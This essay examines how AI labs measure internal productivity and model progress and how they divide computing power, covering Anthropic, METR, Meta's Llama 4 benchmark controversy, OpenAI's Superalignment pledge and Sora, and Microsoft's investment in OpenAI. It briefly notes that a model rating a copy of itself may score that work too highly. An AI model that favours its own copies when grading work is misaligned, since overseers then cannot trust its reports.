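Companies also learn about a model by giving it to their own staff. This is better evidence than a demo in two respects: staff bring tasks they need done, and they see the failures. Anthropic published an unusual amount of this evidence in 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The share depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had disputed an earlier claim by Dario Amodei that the figure was already 90%. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood put the share of merged code at that time nearer to 50%, but thought it would be closer to 90% if the count included single-use scripts. Anthropic later explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or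 more included scripts and experimental code.

Even knowing Claude's exact share of the code wouldn't show how much faster the company works, because Claude may write code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on them, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than that much of an engineer's time.

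The volume of code is an even worse measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. For the third quarter it reported more than 45 times as much. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presented that figure in its headline as a 45-fold increase in productivity. It is hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as productive in three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also lists lines of code changed among its measures of research output, so it has the same problem.

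In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's own models do the rating, and people still supervise the work. If the rating method stays the same, the measure can show that staff are handing over larger pieces of work, but not whether the results are good. A model may also rate work by another copy of itself too highly. If Anthropic uses a newer model for the ratings, even the trend will be hard to interpret.

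Ratings like these also depend heavily on the choice of cases. In another experiment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked various models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had chosen. It preferred those from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results, but put the second in a footnote. An executive who heard only the first would greatly overestimate the model's judgment.

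Anthropic also published a demonstration of Claude doing research by itself on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. This was impressive evidence about the agents, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It was therefore a poor basis for changing how the company trains its main models.

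These measures matter to investors as well as managers. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share-sale filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build its own successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to report high numbers. It also has a safety reason, because high numbers support Amodei's calls for the whole industry to slow down.

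### Developers' estimates of their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. They got the direction wrong even though they were experts who knew the code and had just done the work. If developers all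 make the same mistake, a manager can't correct for it by asking more of them.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to keep people in the study. The developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were therefore the least likely to appear in the data.

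The 19% slowdown is out of date, and METR itself thinks AI probably speeds developers up now. But a newer tool doesn't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed, and a company that polls its staff depends on that judgment.

In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. People may overestimate the benefit of AI partly because they do more of whatever it speeds up, including things that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

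METR advised AI companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers before the people doing the work. Anthropic's poll already told staff to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. METR suspects that people answering such polls instead think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, which would inflate their answers.

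To predict how soon the next model will be ready, executives also have to estimate how much staff productivity gains speed up overall progress, and experts disagree widely about this. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through AI assistance would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as a gain of about 40 times, but guessed that about five times would be enough. If that guess is right and employees really are four times as productive, Anthropic is already progressing nearly twice as fast as it would without AI.

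*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week review of the pace of progress at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. METR studied the company's internal test results, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

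This is better evidence than counts of code or a staff poll because it starts from what the models can do, but outsiders still can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic's private figures were also less clear-cut than its public statement. The public version of its August 2026 risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. The public wording may have been accurate, but it left out how close the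 estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How test scores become misleading

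Test scores do not depend on people's opinions of their own work, but the team that produces the scores can still mislead its executives with them, sometimes unintentionally.

One cause of misleading scores is contamination, which happens when test questions appear in the training text and the model can recall the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but a test of 100 such problems includes 20 that were in its training text and that it now always gets right. It will get those 20 plus 48 of the other 80, for a score of 68. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the problems in GPT-4's exams had appeared in its training data. The company scored each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores. This method deals with exact copies, but reworded questions are harder to find.

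Selective reporting can inflate a score even when every reported number is accurate. If a team tests ten equally good versions of a model on a benchmark where chance variation has a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one will, on average, score about three points too high. If the team reports only that version, executives will see an improvement that doesn't exist. A team can also leave out the benchmarks that went badly, or give its own model more attempts at each question than a rival's model had.

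A team can also train a model for whatever the test rewards. This raises the score, but the model may be no better at anything else. Some of the reinforcement learning runs Meta led had this problem.

Researchers usually know which version they tested and with what settings. An executive may see only the score on a slide, so distortions that the team understands can still affect the executive's decision.

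### Llama 4

Meta faced several of these problems after it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It had promoted the model partly by citing its high rank on LMArena, a public ranking in which people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Meta entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was rated 1417 and came second overall, according to Skila AI. The version of Maverick that developers could download came 32nd. Meta's launch material had described the second-place version as experimental and tuned for conversation, so the company had partly disclosed the substitution. But anyone who looked only at the ranking would have expected the public model to perform as well.

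Critics soon accused Meta of manipulating its results. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied that the team had trained on test questions. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* recounts that he blamed the gap between Meta's results and other people's on differences between the cloud services running the model. That could explain some of the uneven results, but not why Meta entered a different version in the ranking.

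Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave another account as he was leaving to start his own company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had improved its scores by running different versions of the model on different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His departure and his disagreement with Meta's focus on language models gave him reasons to be critical. The switch on LMArena makes his account more credible, though one known case does not prove that the team did this routinely. He and Al-Dahle could both be telling the truth, since LeCun described selective reporting and Al-Dahle denied contamination.

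LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The Decoder quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organization. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay roughly $14 billion to $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun formally reported to him. Meta recruited heavily from rivals. One recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, a researcher from Google DeepMind with a reported salary of $1 million, left after five months, according to eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*.

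eWEEK treats the benchmark controversy as the trigger for the reorganization. The order of events fits, but the evidence for the cause is mainly LeCun's description of how Zuckerberg felt. Llama 4 was also widely considered a flop, and if every score had been reported honestly, Zuckerberg would still have had a disappointing model and rivals who were ahead. The controversy may have affected whom he blamed more than whether he reorganized. LeCun's account also leaves open whether Zuckerberg had believed the inflated scores himself or was angry because the company had been caught using them.

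Although the people who had built Llama 4 lost influence, Meta planned to spend more. On April 30, 2025, less than four weeks after the release, it raised its forecast of capital spending for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. It attributed the increase to more data centers for AI and higher hardware costs.

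## Dividing computing power between teams inside a company

Once a company has chips, its leaders decide which teams can use them. Chips are usually scarce, so giving more to one team means giving fewer to another. If test results influence how a company uses its computing power more than how much it buys, their influence should be easiest to find in these decisions. OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented, partly because its president has described them and partly because former staff have complained about them.

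### Who divides the chips at OpenAI

In a podcast interview that Business Insider reported in 2025, Greg Brockman explained how OpenAI divided its computing power. The senior leaders, then Sam Altman and applications head Fidji Simo, split it between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share among projects. A small operations team kept track of the chips and reassigned them as projects ended.

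In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview given shortly after OpenAI's 2025 deal with the chipmaker AMD, Altman said chip shortages happen "all the time." He said OpenAI almost always gives the chips to research, though research temporarily gives some up when a new feature goes viral. OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides chips between research and products, so outsiders can't check this. Research also includes training the next model behind ChatGPT, so favoring research can still favor commercial work.

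The pressure from products has probably grown since then. In June 2026, Brockman estimated that 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Agents use far more compute per person than ordinary chat, and he wants to bring them to everyone.

OpenAI's leadership also changed in 2026. Simo went on medical leave in the spring and gave up her full-time job in July. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an internal memo divided her duties among Brockman, finance chief Sarah Friar and strategy chief Jason Kwon. Brockman had formally taken over product strategy in May while keeping his work on infrastructure, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control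 of Products at OpenAI* (2026). By August, The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* described him as effectively the company's day-to-day operational leader. Jakub Pachocki was still chief scientist in 2026, and Mark Chen was chief research officer at least early in the year.

A change in reporting lines may have altered how OpenAI divides computing power between research and products. *The power shift inside OpenAI* describes an earlier arrangement in which Altman kept research and compute while Simo took over consumer products, so each side had a senior executive to argue for it. Brockman now runs both the infrastructure and the product teams that want to use it. Altman presumably still speaks for research, but it is unclear whether anyone else can overrule Brockman on behalf of a research team.

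Chen discussed the second split in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He helps choose which ideas get compute in a lab of about 500 people, which involves ranking around 300 internal projects. Because projects compete for the same chips, a good result may not be enough for a project to get them. The projects also have no common measure. One might offer a slightly lower loss, another a higher mathematics score, and a third a way to catch a model lying, so somebody has to judge their relative value.

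Personal conviction seems to matter in these decisions. Chen called reasoning models a major bet that needed the conviction of leaders such as Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes an anonymous person familiar with OpenAI's research, who said that original work was "quite tough" there and that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Chen rejected this description. He and the anonymous source could be describing the same ranking, which people near the bottom would see as political even if those who made it saw it as good judgment.

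### From a small result to a larger allocation

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. If a new project came up between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their team's budget.

Suppose a researcher spends about $2,300 testing a new training method on a small model, and the model's math score rises. The researcher then wants to try the method on a much larger model, which would take 512 chips for six weeks and cost about $1.5 million at $3 per chip-hour. The table shows how this request would move through OpenAI, and which steps someone has described and which are only likely.

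| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The team runs the small experiment within its existing budget. | Inferred from practice at other labs |
| The team lead proposes the larger project, and the research heads compare it with others. | Core Memory for the ranking; the proposal is inferred |
| If the next budget is too far away, the team makes a flex request. | Kahn, for 2023 and 2024; inferred for today |
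| Research executives approve or refuse it. | Kahn, for 2023 and 2024; inferred for today |
| The operations team finds chips on projects that are ending. | Brockman's 2025 account |
| If too few are free, the research heads take some from another project or ask senior leaders for a bigger research share. | Inferred |
| The research heads look at the results before setting the next quarterly budget. | Inferred |

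If the result arrives at a random point in the quarter, the team waits six or seven weeks on average for the next budget. That is a long time when rivals release new models every few months, so the power to grant flex requests matters. An executive who refuses a request may well be right, since the training method that does best in tests on small models is often the wrong one for large models. But a refusal also keeps the team from getting the evidence that would have strengthened its case at the next budget. A team that starts with few chips can stay short of them for this reason alone, even if its ideas are good.

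The same test result can also get a team chips one week and not the next, depending on how many are available. The operations team has chips to hand out when several large projects have just ended, but research may be losing chips if a popular feature has just launched. Someone who later saw only the decision could easily mistake it for a judgment about the science.

### The Superalignment pledge

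In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

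OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to one of these sources, who described several possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, the promise could have meant either 20 or 5 units a year for four years. It could also have meant only 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The words "secured to date" also fixed the base at July 2023, while OpenAI kept buying chips. If its compute tripled every year, even 20 units a year would have been less than 1% of the total by the fourth year. On any reading, OpenAI had promised much less than the fifth of its future compute that many people thought it had promised.

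OpenAI's promise was vague, so it is hard to say exactly when the company broke it. The sources agreed that the team got far less than 20% of the July 2023 compute, but that doesn't show whether it got 5%, 1% or less. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it was not yet behind schedule when it disbanded the team, though disbanding it meant that the team would never receive the rest.

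The refused flex requests are more damaging because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the promise. Kahn's sources said the company routinely turned down the team's requests, even though the team's total was far below the threshold. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. In December 2023, the team published one set of experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

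Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, although he didn't formally leave until the following May. Sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its compute. One source disputed this timing and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

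OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a public post, thanking him and saying that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models became more consequential. They put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. In the passages that Kahn quotes, they neither denied the shortage nor mentioned the 20%. This emphasis on testing could explain why a team working on future models got so little computing power, but they had not told the public of any such change while the team existed.

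The basic claim is credible. The six sources worked in or near one small team, so they are not fully independent. They spoke anonymously, but they had reason to fear losing their jobs or shares if identified. Leike supported them on the record, and OpenAI had an opportunity to deny the story.

The evidence that the team lost its compute because it lost its sponsor is weaker. OpenAI was short of chips throughout this period, and Kahn doesn't report how often it refused flex requests from other teams. If it refused most of them, its refusals of this team's requests are evidence that chips were scarce and say little about its view of safety. And if the dissenting source was right, Sutskever failed to get the team enough compute even while he was chief scientist and on the board. The accounts can both be true if the team was always short of compute and had even less once he had gone.

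Sutskever had also supported work on reasoning models, and that work survived his departure. OpenAI released the preview of o1 four months after it disbanded Superalignment. Reasoning still had a powerful supporter in Pachocki, but it also raised scores on mathematics and coding tests and led to a product that customers would pay for, so we can't tell how much of its success was due to him. Superalignment was preparing for systems that did not exist yet, and no small experiment could show that its methods would work on them. A project like that depends more on a leader who already believes in it, and is more vulnerable when that leader leaves.

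Superalignment was a research team, and it had to compete for computing power with other researchers as well as with ChatGPT. The executives who refused its requests were responsible for both research and products. Altman's preference for research over products would therefore not have ended the team's shortage of computing power.

OpenAI has since changed who is responsible for safety. Under the 2025 reporting lines, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, had been expected to report directly to Altman. When he left in July 2026, Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. That executive could give safety projects chips without having to persuade another department. But if the executive decided against those projects, nobody of equal rank would be responsible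 for objecting.

Brockman told Stratechery later in 2026 that "so much of the compute" for OpenAI's Astra model went into safety and alignment. He gave no figure and did not explain what counted, so outsiders have much the same difficulty checking such claims as they did in 2023. They could check a pledge that stated how many chip-hours would be used each quarter, what work qualified and who would report the total.

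### Why OpenAI ended Sora

Sora was OpenAI's family of video-generating models and the app built around them. In the a16z interview, Altman defended spending scarce chips on Sora. He conceded that it did not look relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But he was willing to bet that models of how the physical world behaves would matter more than people thought. He also wanted the public to see how quickly AI-generated video was improving. He said Sora would get only a small part of OpenAI's compute.

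OpenAI had shut Sora down by April 2026. Bill Peebles, who led it, announced his departure that month, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman explained the decision to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The company's top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those. Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, so OpenAI would have had to keep improving two separate technologies. It kept image generation, which was also popular and used for entertainment, because that ran on the GPT architecture. It also kept some of the Sora research for use in robotics.

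Months later, Brockman emphasized the market more, telling Stratechery that OpenAI couldn't prioritize the entertainment side of consumer products. This fits his earlier explanation, but OpenAI kept image generation, which suggests that the shared technology mattered more than whether the product was for fun.

Brockman also told Kantrowitz why he was so confident in the GPT series. A physicist had given one of its models a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. After a result like that, Brockman said, "you have to double down, you have to triple down". Brockman also tested each new model by asking it to build a website that had once taken him months. Through most of 2025 this took about four hours and many prompts, but in December a model did it in one attempt. He thought new models had gone from doing about 20% of people's tasks to about 80%.

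This is unusually direct evidence that demonstrations can influence how a company divides its compute, because it comes from one of the people who made the decision and the demonstrations came before it. But Brockman was defending a decision OpenAI had already made, and he chose which successes to describe. The 80% figure was his impression, and he didn't say how anyone had measured it. He also didn't compare these results with anything Sora had done.

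Competition probably mattered too. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding tools work on messy, real projects, though he believed it had caught up. In August a source told Axios that Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic among business customers (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Even with the same physics result, OpenAI could have kept Sora if it had been comfortably ahead in that market.

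Brockman did not say how many chips the decision freed. If Altman was right that Sora used only a small part of the total, ending it can't have relieved the shortage much. It may have helped more by freeing the time of the engineers and managers who had to support a second kind of model. Sora had the chief executive's public support, which Superalignment lacked in its last months, but the company still dropped Sora within about half a year of his defending it.

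### Google and Meta

Google also has to provide chips for its cloud business, which rents them to customers. In February 2025 Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, Google gives up rent on each chip it keeps for its DeepMind researchers or its search engine, and its finance staff can estimate how much. The value of a research project is much harder to estimate, which could put research at a disadvantage. Google also can't easily take back chips it has promised to a customer under contract, whereas OpenAI can move chips away from an internal team within the quarter.

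In 2025, Meta mainly had to divide its computing power between generative AI and the systems that select posts and advertisements for its apps. Susan Li, its finance chief, said in January that most of its capital spending would go to the core business of apps and advertising. In July, after the reorganization that followed Llama 4, Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta Superintelligence Labs would have by far the most compute per researcher in the industry. Both statements can be true, because a small group can have a lot of compute per person and still use a modest share of the company's chips. Compute per researcher is a useful figure for recruiting, since researchers can use it to estimate roughly how long they will wait for chips. The lab's share of Meta's total compute, which Zuckerberg did not give, would be more useful to investors.

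## Why Microsoft financed OpenAI

Microsoft refused to give OpenAI more discounted computing power in early 2018, then invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. Elon Musk's lawsuit made public many of Microsoft executives' emails from those years, so this is the best-documented case of executives weighing evidence about AI before committing large sums to it. The emails give some support to three explanations: Microsoft's leaders may have been impressed by OpenAI's technical results, feared Google and Amazon, or expected OpenAI to become a very large customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

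Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits, which probably include too many emails about profit and too few routine technical assessments. Microsoft was a defendant, and its executives testified in 2026, when they knew the investment had paid off. The trial did not settle whose account of the executives' motives was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

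### The Dota 2 proposal

Microsoft at first treated OpenAI as a form of advertising. OpenAI had been using Amazon's cloud, and in 2016 Microsoft won its business by offering $60 million of Azure computing for $10 million. According to GeekWire, Microsoft staff listed the benefits in an internal slide deck, including a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics chips and the chance to attract developers and startups. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. OpenAI was on course to use up the computing in half that time.

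In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at Dota 2, a video game usually played in teams of five. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, emailed Sam Altman to congratulate him. Altman soon asked Nadella for help with the full team game, saying the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". He estimated that the project would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices and said OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

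Altman was offering a demonstration and a prediction. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, responded that the deal would make sense only if it directly brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. In an email a few days later, he put the loss at about $150 million and called the deal "a non-starter". Earlier public versions of that email omitted the loss figure.

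The terms of the 2016 deal make Zander's figure plausible. Microsoft expected to receive $10 million and lose $15 million, which implies that computing with a list price of $60 million cost Microsoft about $25 million to supply. At the same ratio, $300 million of computing would cost it about $125 million. Zander apparently assumed that OpenAI would contribute very little.

Zander was willing to help OpenAI if the deal broke even, or if the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense, because he thought the fame of Altman and Musk would help Azure. But Microsoft's marketing staff had understood from Nadella that the company did not want to promote machines beating humans, so a more spectacular victory might have been bad publicity.

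Altman then made a smaller request, offering to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox gaming business in return for another $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits. At the 2016 ratio, those credits would have cost Microsoft about $15 million to $20 million. The Xbox team liked the idea but wouldn't pay for it.

### The refusal in January 2018

Nadella asked his executives for their views on OpenAI in January 2018. Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in AGI, and Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft or any of its partners. But he complained that he "can't tell what research they are doing", or how it could help Microsoft get ahead. He thought Microsoft was renting hardware to OpenAI at a discount and learning nothing from it.

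Microsoft's executives were also unimpressed. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was highly skeptical and wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supply of chips that any company could provide. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, had suggested to Greg Brockman that the companies work on AI that extends human abilities, but sensed little interest.

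In the passages that reporters have quoted, the executives relied on what Musk had said, a visit a year earlier and a video game, and cited no benchmarks or research papers. They were right to doubt that AGI was imminent, but OpenAI could build something valuable even if it fell far short of AGI. Zander proposed a more useful test, writing that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce no unique technology that could give its cloud partner an advantage.

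Zander and Scott both worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott imagined OpenAI leaving "in a huff" and criticizing Azure. Zander feared that it would then produce a major innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitors. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) emphasizes this fear, which was clearly genuine. Microsoft still turned down even OpenAI's smaller request, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. The emails from this period show that the executives decided mainly on cost, because they saw neither a technical result they could use nor enough revenue to cover the financial loss.

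### A different offer

OpenAI's offer had changed by the time Microsoft invested. In March 2018, Scott learned that OpenAI planned a commercial arm and asked colleagues whether its big donors knew. He testified that over dinner later that year, Altman told him about a $500 million funding round for a new company that would limit investors' profits. Scott also learned that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, was investing in it, GeekWire reported from the trial. Hoffman's support probably made OpenAI more credible to Microsoft. His investment also gave one of Microsoft's directors a personal stake in the new company.

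OpenAI's computing bills had also grown. According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, Nadella testified that by 2018 Microsoft was no longer comfortable treating them as a marketing expense. Under OpenAI's new structure, Microsoft could get much more for its money, including a share of the profits, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. The license and joint work on supercomputers addressed Nadella's complaint that Microsoft was learning nothing. His opinion of OpenAI may therefore have changed less than the jump from a refused discount to a $1 billion investment suggests.

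### Scott's email of June 2019

Scott's opinion changed a great deal. On June 12, 2019, he sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that later became public in the US antitrust case against Google, so Musk's lawyers were not the first to choose it. Confino (2024) describes it as four pages long and mostly redacted.

In the readable part of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of AI labs when they were competing over games, and called this a mistake. OpenAI, Google Brain and Google's DeepMind had since used the infrastructure they built for games to make language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. The game results that failed to persuade Microsoft in 2017 had therefore been a sign of something valuable, but Scott recognized this only when he saw the language models.

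Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft already had the design, but took about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had BERT at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott also reported that Google Search had jumped 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and he credited models like BERT. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

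The failed attempt to copy BERT was strong evidence because Microsoft's own engineers had spent six months on it, no outsider had picked the task to impress them, and a missing design could not explain the delay. The jump in Google's score is weaker evidence about the cause, since Google could have improved its search engine in other ways at the same time. Both findings came before a $1 billion commitment and helped justify it. They suggest that test results can substantially affect how much computing power companies buy, as well as how they use it.

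But most of this evidence was about Google. It showed that Microsoft needed to catch up, but not that it should do so by investing in OpenAI. Gates preferred to build the technology in-house, and Nadella testified that he was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Scott argued against this in an appendix to a confidential memo that he and Amy Hood, the finance chief, sent to Microsoft's board in June. He wrote that "gaps in experience and talent" would make a separate program slow and risky. He also argued that Azure needed a customer with extremely demanding AI work, because that work would show Microsoft what infrastructure it had to build. Google's own researchers already gave it this advantage.

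Nadella may already have favored the deal and welcomed Scott's email as a good argument for it. He replied the same day, copying in Hood, and wrote that the email explained why "I want us to do this". He later testified that he and Scott had driven the decision because they considered OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. The email partly supports this account, since it shows that Scott took language models more seriously than games. But Nadella gave this explanation after the GPT models had succeeded, and the readable part of the email doesn't compare OpenAI's research with the alternatives in detail.

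Hood was more interested in cloud revenue. In July she wrote that OpenAI's limit on profits was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or very altruistic. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to gain far more from Azure revenue than from its capped return on the investment.

Microsoft would also get some of its money back quickly. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would use Azure to train and run its software. Suppose OpenAI spent $800 million of the $1 billion on Azure, and supplying that computing cost Microsoft $400 million. Microsoft would then have spent a net $600 million and still have its license and its share of any profits. If OpenAI kept growing, it would keep buying Azure computing with money from other sources.

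Microsoft's board approved the investment, and the companies announced it in July 2019. The deal gave Microsoft approval rights over major decisions at OpenAI. Of the three explanations for the investment, fear of Google has the best support in the 2019 emails, followed by expected cloud revenue. OpenAI's own results have less support, though the redacted passages may contain more.

The deal puzzled some observers, according to a second article by Fortune (2019), published two days after the announcement. One pointed out that Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions.

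### The 2021 investment

Within six months of the 2019 deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In September 2020 news emerged that Microsoft had an exclusive license to the model. Microsoft's own engineers could use what OpenAI had made, so Microsoft had better evidence about OpenAI than the visit and Musk's word it had relied on before.

The executives' main recorded worry at this stage was the perception that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and notes from an October 2020 meeting show Microsoft's leaders discussing this perception. Nadella thought they should consider Musk's point of view.

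In February 2021, during negotiations over another investment, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was willing to change the proposed terms significantly in Microsoft's favor. He said he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies agreed in March on an investment of up to $2 billion, which Microsoft did not disclose until January 2023.

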